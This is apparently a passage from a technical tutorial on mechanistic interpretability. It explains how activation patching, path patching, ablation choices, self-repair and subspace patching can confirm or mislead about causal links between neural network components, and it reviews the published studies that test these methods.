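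Stability can even favour a confounded pair over a real link. Suppose B copies A on 10% of prompts and is an independent fair coin flip on the rest. On that 10%, setting A determines B. Across all prompts, though, the two agree only 55% of the time, and with 1,000 prompts G is around 10, below the threshold of 21. A new sample would exceed the threshold roughly 8% of the time, so stability selection would discard the link. Real effects may often be this uneven. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that a component's causal effect varies considerably from one input to the next, even when calculated exactly.

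Resampling is more informative if the analyst leaves out whole sources of text instead of single prompts. In the earlier example with two templates, an ordinary bootstrap would reproduce the correlation of 0.36 in nearly every sample. Leaving out either template would reduce the correlation to zero, but the analyst could do this only if they had recorded which template each prompt came from.

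## How interventions test a link between components

All the checks on recordings use values of A that the network computed from the prompt, so some feature of the prompt may always influence both A and B. Setting A by hand rules this out, because A then no longer depends on Z or anything else in the prompt.

### Setting A in the example networks

In the confounded network, B follows Z whatever value A has. If the analyst sets A to 1 on every prompt, B still equals 1 on 90% of the French prompts and 10% of the others, which is half of all prompts. In the genuine network, B follows the value that the analyst put in. The table shows how often B equals 1:

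| Network | Recorded prompts with A = 1 | After setting A to 1 | After setting A to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Genuine | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Third network, where B recomputes A's value | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Setting A also lets the analyst create the missing cases that made adjustment fail. For example, in the recordings A is never 0 on a French prompt without a flip, but the analyst can force it to 0 on such a prompt.

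The probabilities in the table are averages, so they understate how clear the evidence is. In the genuine network, B either copies or reverses A, depending on B's own flip feature, so switching A changes B on every prompt, while in the confounded network it never does. Rerunning one prompt with A switched is therefore enough to tell the two networks apart, which no number of recorded prompts could do.

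Comparing runs on the same prompt can also reveal a link that averages across prompts miss. If B is the exclusive or of A and an independent fair bit, B equals 1 on half the prompts whether the analyst sets A to 0 or 1, but switching A changes B on every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take the absolute value of each estimated effect before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

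In a real network, almost any change to A slightly alters a later B, if only through layer normalisation. The analyst therefore has to judge whether the change in B is large, for instance by comparing it with how much B normally varies between prompts.

Editing the prompt cannot replace setting A. For example, translating a text from French into English changes Z, and B changes with it in both networks.

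### Patching a whole component

Activation patching sets A to a value that it takes on some other prompt:

1. Run the network on a prompt x, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record B and the output.
2. Run it on a second prompt x′, such as "The Louvre is in", and save A's activation, a(x′).
3. Run it on x again, but overwrite A's activation with a(x′) and let everything after A respond.
4. Compare B and the output with their values in step 1.

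The two prompts come from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). For an ablation, the analyst skips step 2 and inserts zero or an average.

The change in B is A's total effect on B for this pair of prompts. It includes influence through every component in between, so it shows whether A affects B but not whether there is a direct link.

To test whether A affects B, the analyst should record B. Most studies measure only the output, usually as the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer, but this does not show whether A affects B. A can change the output without changing B, because many other components read the stream. B can also respond strongly to A without affecting the output, if no later component depends on B for that task.

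The effect of a patch can also depend on its direction. In an earlier example, B equals 1 only if A equals 1 and the text has numbered clauses. Setting A to 1 on a chat message without numbering doesn't change B, but setting A to 0 on a contract turns B off. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the reverse pattern for a component that needs only one of its two inputs, and stress that the two directions of patching are not mirror images.

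### Testing a single link

In path patching, the analyst changes A's output only where B reads it. The residual stream is a sum, so this means replacing one term. If r is the stream that B reads on prompt x, then

r′ = r − a(x) + a(x′).

The analyst computes B from r′, while every other component still receives a(x). *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies the same formula to links between layers in Mamba, a non-transformer language model that also has a residual stream. The analyst has to recompute layer normalisation for r′, so the test includes A's effect on the divisor. If B is an attention head, the analyst can use r′ for only its queries, keys or values to learn which of them A affects. To measure how much the link matters for the output, the analyst then runs the rest of the network with B's new activation.

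Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching, defined direct effects slightly more broadly than the formula does, by including routes from A to B through MLP layers. They ran GPT-2 small on x and x′, then ran it on x again with A's output from x′ and every other head held at its output from x. They recomputed the MLP layers and layer normalisation in this third run and saved the resulting input to B. In a fourth run, they gave B that input and recomputed everything after it. They measured the change in the model's output, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so they could have missed links that affect B without affecting the answer.

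Either the total effect or the direct effect can be 0 when the other is not. Suppose patching A raises B's input by 2 through the direct link and lowers it by 2 through an MLP layer between them. The total effect is 0, even though the direct link exists. If A acts on B only through the MLP layer, the total effect may be large, but the formula gives a direct effect of 0.

An experiment can intervene on two components and still not test the link between them. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) restores components in a run on a corrupted prompt to their values from a clean prompt. Its score for the link from component u to component v is the effect on the output of restoring both, minus the effect of restoring u alone. According to the paper, a large score means v passes on part of u's effect.

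The example networks show why this interpretation is doubtful. Suppose the output is A + B, both components equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and there are no flips. In the genuine network, restoring A also restores B, so the output rises to 2. Restoring B as well adds nothing, so the real link scores 0. In the confounded network, restoring A raises the output only to 1. Restoring B as well raises it to 2, so the false link scores 1.

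Path patching can also test a whole explanation if the analyst replaces every input the explanation treats as irrelevant. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, did this for two induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. On the simplest account, an induction head needs only the current token, the token it copies and the output of the previous-token head. They kept these inputs to the two heads, replaced their other inputs with values from unrelated text, and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token.

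The simple account explained 28% of the induction heads' effect, on a scale where 0% is the result of replacing all their inputs. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also kept what other first-layer heads had computed from the same few tokens, the figure rose to 49%. The induction heads therefore depend on much more than the links in the simple account.

### The value put in A's place

The easiest way to replace A's output is to set it to zero, but A may never output zero on real text. Wang and colleagues found that this method, called zero ablation, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on A's average output.

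Inserting the average removes whatever varies among the prompts used to compute it and keeps whatever is constant. The average can be as unnatural as zero. In the example networks, the average of A is 0.5, a value A never takes, and the description of the genuine network doesn't specify how B would respond to it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this concern about both zeros and averages as a reason for using an activation from another prompt.

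The patched activation can come from a random prompt or from the other half of a minimal pair. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda recommends pairs that differ in one key detail. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark, so patching between them doesn't change what component A computes about the language or the kind of sentence. Patching from a random prompt changes all three at once.

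Replacing A's value at random fills gaps in the recordings, but the new value can be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state, even if A often takes that value. In the example networks, A differs from Z on 10% of ordinary prompts, but on half of them after a random replacement. In a real network, some of the new combinations might never occur in ordinary text, and B might respond to them strangely.

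Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much such clashes matter. They distinguish the damage from deleting A's information from the damage caused by misleading information in the inserted value. To reduce the latter, they searched for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where the minimal pairs replaced the names with random ones:

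| Replacement | Damage with the best constant, relative to this replacement | Rank correlation with minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Average | 33% | 0.83 |
| Random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Minimal pair | 89% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. Minimal pairs did far better than zero ablation. Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform without A, and the best constant suits that question. It seems a less natural choice for testing a link, where the aim is to see whether B responds when A changes from one realistic value to another.

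The method of intervention also affects tests of whole circuits. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that this percentage rose with the number of prompts in the average, and was lower when activations from random prompts were used instead. It also found that the median was well over 100% when individual links at specific token positions were removed instead of whole heads.

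### How a confounder can return

An ablation removes the confounder Z from the comparison only if the replacement value is independent of the current prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation, and use "partial ablation" when the replacement depends on the prompt.

Suppose the analyst takes each replacement value from another prompt in the same language. The inserted value then has a 10% chance of differing from Z, just as the original did. In the confounded network, B equals 1 in 82% of runs with an inserted 1 and 18% of runs with an inserted 0. The recorded correlation therefore reappears, even though the analyst intervened in every run. The analyst can avoid mistaking it for an effect of the inserted value by comparing each patched run with the ordinary run on the same prompt, because B is identical in both.

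Matching can also make a real link look weaker. In the genuine network, a replacement from the same language differs from A's value on only 18% of prompts, so B changes equally often. With replacements from random prompts, B would change on 50%. Minimal pairs have this limitation by design, since they reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. Patching will not reveal components that recognise political leaders in general, because both prompts activate them equally.

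A pair of inputs that differs in several features causes another kind of confounding. Suppose x is a French contract and x′ is an English chat message. If patching A changes B, then A affects B. But the analyst can't conclude that A passes information about the language to B, because A may have changed in response to the type of document.

Such differences are easy to overlook. For example, a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, but it also moves the answer from the second name in the prompt to the first. Heimersheim and Nanda note that swapping the two opening names as well keeps the answer in second place, so only its identity changes.

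### Removing single heads from GPT-2 small

An intervention with a sensible replacement value can still fail if the program inserts the value in the wrong place. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in an existing program for removing attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer first computes 64 numbers per head at each token. It then multiplies the results of all 12 heads by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The program set 64 of these 768 numbers to zero, but each of them already contained contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, it should have zeroed that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

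Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects under the wrong and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057. The two versions shared none of their five most important heads, which would happen about 84% of the time if the rankings were unrelated. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no heads in common.

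The measure of performance can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer, which can still fall in both cases.

Picking the five largest effects out of 144 exaggerates them, because some are large partly by luck. Huang therefore chose the five heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. On average, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Randomly chosen sets of five heads averaged 0.03 nats, and sets of other heads from the same layers averaged 0.05. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had an average effect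 as large as that of the selected heads.

These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may not be specialised for it. Their average effect was 0.14 nats larger on copying than on addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.06 nats, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. On DistilGPT2, the selected heads' difference was 0.49 nats, and no random set reached it.

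Three of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which need the output of an earlier head. Huang doesn't claim that they are, and acknowledges that zero ablation may cause some of the effect by producing activations that never occurred in training. The study also measures effects only on the output, so it doesn't show which components read these heads. The same controls would be useful for testing a link between two components, A and B. If patching other heads in A's layer changes B as much as patching A does, B's response to A is weak evidence of a link between them.

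### The cost of testing every link

The earlier estimate of more than 11 million runs for 1,000 prompts and a 12-layer transformer is based on measuring each link's effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues allow two runs for each link and prompt, which would double the estimate.

Measuring effects on B takes much less compute. One patched run gives A's total effect on every later component, so patching each of the 156 components in turn takes 156 runs per prompt, or 156,000 in all. For direct effects, the analyst can find r′ by addition and subtraction, as the LessWrong post *how to do patching fast* points out, and then needs to recompute only B.

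This still doesn't make it practical to patch every neuron in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They use attribution patching, which replaces the patched run with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = (a(x′) − a(x)) · g.

Here g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to A's activation on prompt x, which is the rate at which the measure changes when A's activation changes slightly. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once in three passes. Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, uses the same three passes for links. If the analyst takes the gradient of B's activation instead of the output measure, the same calculation estimates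 A's effect on B.

The linear estimate can fail badly when the change is large. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher than the second's, so its weight is nearly 1. If patching A changes the difference to −10, the weight falls to nearly 0. But small changes around 10 barely affect the weight, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors for queries and keys, and corrected them by recomputing the attention weights exactly. The estimate can also miss important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either effect can make the estimated total much too small.

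The variation between prompts that Méloux and colleagues found increases the computation required. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a link's exact effect was often close to half its mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 pairs of prompts has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The same precision takes 400 pairs if the standard deviation equals the mean. Using more pairs does not correct the systematic error of a linear estimate such as edge attribution patching.

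A strong link can still have effects that vary across prompts. In the genuine network, switching A from 0 to 1 raises B on 82% of prompts and lowers it on 18%. The average effect is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.77, or 1.2 times the mean, even though A affects B on every prompt.

The variation matters more when researchers turn the estimates into a circuit, because small changes can push a link above or below the threshold. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and extracted a circuit each time. On average, 56% of the links that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 80% for calling a circuit stable.

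Gradient estimates are therefore most useful for deciding what to patch first. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimates and then patch the highest-ranked ones, which exposes false positives. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put an upper bound on the size of any effect they missed.

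## Reading a score and an intervention together

According to Mechanistic Validity, a relationship is confounded if transfer entropy from A to B is high but an intervention has no effect. This rule is correct for the confounded example network, where setting A never changes B, but it doesn't specify where the effect should appear. The follow-up tests on the same page start with activation patching, which most studies score by the model's output, and the output can stay the same for reasons unrelated to any common cause.

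The example networks show what goes wrong. Suppose each one has an output that copies a single variable:

| Network | Output copies | Score for A and B | Altering the link changes B | Altering A changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | B | 0.32 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine | Z | 0.32 bits | Yes | No |
| Confounded | B | 0.32 bits | No | No |
| Confounded | A | 0.32 bits | No | Yes |

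An analyst who applies the rule to the output will blame a common cause in the genuine network whose output copies Z, even though A affects B on every prompt. The analyst will also miss the confounding in the confounded network whose output copies A, because A affects the output there but not B.

### Two measurements for a high-scoring pair

The remedy is to measure each effect separately, using path patching to see whether the link changes B and activation patching to see whether A changes the output. As before, very slight changes don't count.

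| | Output changes when A is altered | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| B changes when the link is altered | Link in possible use | Real link, unused or compensated |
| B stays the same | A acts by another route | Probably a confounded link |

Use of a link is only "possible" because A might change B and separately change the output through other components. To test whether the network uses the link, the analyst passes B's new activation to the rest of the network while every other component still receives A's original output. If the output changes about as much as it did when A changed everywhere, the link probably carries most of A's effect on this task.

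If altering the link changes B but not the output, the analyst can alter it again while holding all later components at their original activations. If the output now changes, those components had been compensating. If it still doesn't, B may affect the output only through the frozen components, so the next step is to unfreeze them and patch B itself. If patching B has no effect on the output, the link into B is probably unused for the task.

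If neither B nor the output responds, a common cause is the leading explanation, but A may still affect B through a component in between. The analyst can check this by patching all of A and recording B. To look for direct evidence of a common cause, the analyst can then find an earlier component C that changes both A and B when patched, and repeat the patch with A held at its original value. If B still changes, C affects B by a route that bypasses A. Changing Z while holding A fixed changes B in the confounded network but not in the genuine one, where B depends on Z only through A.

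The remaining case, in which A changes the output but doesn't change B through the link, is probably the easiest to misread. A researcher who sees a high score for the pair and a large effect of A on the output may wrongly conclude that A acts directly on B. Path patching from A to other components can find the real route to the output. As before, patching all of A and recording B tests whether A also influences B indirectly.

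### Information without effect, and effect without information

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two theoretical counterexamples to the idea that information predicts the effect of an intervention. The paper measures information as how much a node's activation reveals about a chosen "message", such as a person's race or gender, either alone or together with other activations in the same layer.

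One counterexample is a node that computes a feature strongly correlated with the message but has outgoing weights that are all zero. Removing the node changes nothing, yet it will have a high score with any later component that also responds to the message. Every such link is false, and in this case the analyst could find that out by looking at the weights.

The other is a gate. A message M, which is 0 or 1, and an independent variable W enter the next node with equal weights, and that node outputs their sum or 0, whichever is larger. If W is 0, the output is M. If W is below −1, the sum is negative and the output is 0 whatever M is. So W contains no information about M but controls whether the output depends on M.

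For example, let M be a fair bit and let W be 0 or −2 with equal probability. The output is then 1 on a quarter of inputs and shares 0.31 bits with M. Removing W's node fixes W at 0, which raises the shared information to 1 bit. An analyst who tested only the nodes that are informative about the message would never test W's node.

A pairwise score would do better in this case, since W and the output also share 0.31 bits. The counterexample is therefore a stronger objection to searching for information about a particular message than to scoring pairs of components. The exclusive-or example is the harder case for pairwise scores. Venkatesh and colleagues concluded only that theory could not settle the matter by itself, and then pruned trained networks to see how well information flow predicts the effects of pruning.

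### Real causes that show no effect

Suppose the output is max(A, A′), the larger of two activations, and both activations are 1 on a French prompt and 0 on an English one. On the French prompt, setting either activation to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. Only setting both to 0 lowers it. But on the English prompt, setting A alone to 1 raises the output to 1.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this as an OR gate and contrasts it with AND gates, which need both inputs, and adders, which sum them. It compares noising, which inserts activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, with denoising, which inserts activations from a normal run into a corrupted one. Noising finds every input of an AND gate but misses inputs of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Either one finds the inputs of an adder. An analyst who wants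 to rule out a link therefore has to patch in both directions.

The same paper shows why a link's absence from a published circuit is only weak evidence that the link doesn't exist. The smallest circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate, so a search for small circuits will drop the other inputs even though they are real.

Redundancy can also hide the link from A to B. If B is max(A, A′) and both inputs detect French, A and B will have a high score, but B won't change when the analyst removes A on French prompts. The pair then looks like a clear case of confounding. This is most likely to happen with good detectors of a shared feature, which are also the components with the highest scores.

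*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares the problem to a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a simple counterfactual test finds that neither one caused it to break. Two causes like these needn't do the same job in general. A neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both push a later component towards country names. They might look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts could distinguish them.

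Removing components in groups would detect redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. The 12-layer transformer has 620,620 groups of three components, and each group needs its own run on every prompt. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, and also suggests injecting high activations into inactive components. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, where effects more often add up, so each component has some measurable effect of its own.

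#### Later components that compensate

There is better evidence for backups that become active only after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer makes another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this compensation for single heads across several model families and on general text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output alone adds to the model's score (the logit) for the correct next token. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the logit by that amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

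Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and replaced each head's output with one from unrelated text. Many heads showed self-repair, though on average it was incomplete. The amount of self-repair also varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head.

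Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever remains. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They recommend freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the divisor most.

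Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of the repair to what they call erasure. For example, an early component P might add x to a logit, and a later component N might respond to P by subtracting 0.7x. Removing P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If P is A and N is B, the link between them is real and is the reason removing A has only a small effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda note that a third component could instead drive P and N in opposite directions, so the analyst has to remove P and watch N to confirm the link.

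Rushing and Nanda are fairly reassuring about the threat self-repair poses to circuit analysis. Circuit analysis only has to decide whether a component matters, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom changes the conclusion, except in borderline cases or on narrow sets of prompts where the repair is complete. For a claim about a single link to B, a simpler protection is to record B itself, because components after B can hide a change from the output but can't undo it in B.

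#### Effects that do not pass along a chain

Even without compensation, A can affect B and B can affect the output while A has no effect on the output. Mueller illustrates this with the philosopher Ned Hall's example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never rolled.

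A simple network can behave the same way. Let B be 1 when A is 0 and 2 when A is 1, and let the output be 1 whenever B is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Switching A always changes B, and setting B to 0 changes the output, but switching A never changes the output. Showing that A affects B and that B affects the output therefore doesn't establish that A affects the output, so the analyst has to test the whole path. Mueller expects such failures to be common in neural networks, because a single component rarely determines the next one and there are usually many routes around it.

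The choice of what to measure affects which links a study can find. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but no links into it, because the search kept only components with an effect on the output. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found a chain of features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. But using this target also brings in features that matter only for quirks of the prompts, such as citation markers.

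#### Measures that barely move

A null result may also come from how a study scores the output. Accuracy can miss a large loss of confidence, as in Huang's copying task. On the task with two names, GPT-2 small typically makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A patch that halves the difference between their logits still leaves the right name nearly six times as likely.

Percentages of the logit difference have the opposite weakness. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference halves even though the probability barely changes. Reporting the original difference next to the percentage avoids both mistakes.

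### Effects that ordinary runs never have

An intervention can also make a link look more important than it is. Suppose B responds to A only when A is above 3, and A never exceeds 1 on real text. Setting A to 5 will change B because the weights allow that influence, but the influence never occurs when the network processes real text. Zero and average ablation both carry this risk.

Using a value from a real prompt removes this problem when the whole component is patched, but the problem can return when a researcher patches only part of an activation. Many researchers think features correspond more closely to directions in activation space than to whole components. In subspace patching, they therefore replace an activation's value along a chosen direction with the value from another prompt and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

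Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x,

hidden activations = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also follows x but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal in h₃.

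Here, confounding affects the intervention itself. In ordinary runs, h₁ does not influence the output, and the two are correlated only because both depend on x. The patch takes the difference between the two prompts from h₁ and sends it through h₂, which turns that correlation into a measurable effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They looked at the MLP layer in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names. This method uses gradient descent to find directions that respond to interventions as a hypothesised algorithm would, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

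| What the patch replaced | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what three later heads important for the task can't read, and all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is what the layer's output matrix discards. Most of the effect there depends on this part, which can't reach the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect isn't good evidence of something the layer learned.

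#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see the results as facts about distributed representations. They argue that removing the disconnected part can lead to good explanations being rejected too. In the three-unit network, the direction of h₃ splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the effective part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

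That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, but Makelov and colleagues' formula is for directions of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 makes the output 5 again, and the test no longer rejects h₃. But the misleading direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect it. The three-unit network therefore illustrates how the problem arises, but we can't use it to check whether this test detects the problem.

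The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues, who often see about 85% in their own work, take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had in effect already replied that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Both may be right, since patching a direction can have a large effect even if the network doesn't use that direction.

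Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair, so the direction might do no more than produce the other prompt's answer.

Makelov and colleagues also concede that the MLP layer might contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be strange if all of these layers contained cancelling signals. This argument is plausible but not a proof. An analyst who finds an effect along one direction should also patch the whole component and, where possible, look for the same feature in the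 residual stream, which later components at that position must take as input.

### Unstated assumptions

Every verdict in the table of four cases depends on identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the evidence. Examples are that no backup took over and that the patch didn't open an unused route. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state these assumptions. Of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods, none had a section devoted to them. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five of the ten treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needs.

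A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper. The coders also agreed little on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure of success for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

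The ten-paper audit is firmer because it included searches of the main text. But a single coder did it, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't offer it as an estimate for the whole field. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict criterion. Even Makelov and colleagues' paper, which is largely about how a patch can mislead, counts as having none.

Lin and Liu propose that authors should

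- state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association,
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim,
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them,
- test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it, and
- discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

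Researchers who claim that a high-scoring link from A to B is confounded would state three assumptions. These are that no redundant input to B hid the effect, that the replacement values differed enough from A's own to change B if the link were real, and that their measure could have detected a change of the size they were looking for. They could test the first by patching in both directions, the second by reporting how much A changed, and the third by patching a component already known to affect B.

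## Studies that checked observational findings by intervention

Several studies have scored the parts of a trained network from recordings, altered or removed the high-scoring parts, and compared the results. They mostly measured the effect on an output, so they test whether a high score predicts that a part matters, not whether one part affects another.

### Information flow and pruning

Venkatesh and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021, motivated by brain surgery. Clinicians can record from many more sites in a brain than they can safely stimulate, so it would help if recordings suggested where to intervene. The researchers used small artificial neural networks as stand-ins for the brain. In each network, they tracked information about the label it was meant to predict and about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, that ideally should not affect the prediction.

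To estimate how much a neuron's activation reveals about a message, they trained a classifier to guess the message from it. If the message is a fair bit and the classifier is right with probability a, the activation carries at least

1 − h(a) bits,

where h is the coin-flip entropy used earlier. An accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees 0.53 bits. The neuron's score was the most information it added to any set of other neurons in its layer. Since all the edges leaving a neuron carry the same activation, Venkatesh and colleagues multiplied this score by the size of each edge's weight to get a score for the edge. They then deleted each edge separately and measured the change in the network's accuracy, or in its bias, meaning how much its output revealed about the protected attribute.

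They did this for 100 randomly initialised networks in each of four settings. One used artificial data and a single hidden layer of three neurons. Two used census records of 10,600 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. One of these had one hidden layer of three neurons, and the other had two. The last setting used handwritten digits and five hidden layers of six neurons. The task was to tell 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even.

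The table gives, for each layer of edges, the correlation between an edge's score and the change in accuracy or bias after deleting that edge. The correlation would be −1 if the drop in accuracy or bias were exactly proportional to the score.

| Networks | Label score and accuracy | Attribute score and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
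| Census, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for 59% of the variance in the effect of deletion, and the strongest for the digits accounts for less than 4%. Each network has two output neurons that carry the same binary answer, so deleting an edge into one leaves the other intact, which may explain the weak results in the last layer.

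Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether information flows can suggest targets for interventions in neural circuits. They concluded that they can, and their results support this for the smallest networks. They gradually weakened the edges that carried the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label. In networks trained on artificial data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. On the census data, choosing edges at random gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy than choosing them by information flow.

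It is less clear how much of the success is due to information. The score includes the weight, and deleting a large weight tends to have a larger effect than deleting a small one. Two edges from the same neuron differ in score only because of their weights. The study compares pruning by score with random pruning, but a comparison with pruning by weight alone would have been more informative.

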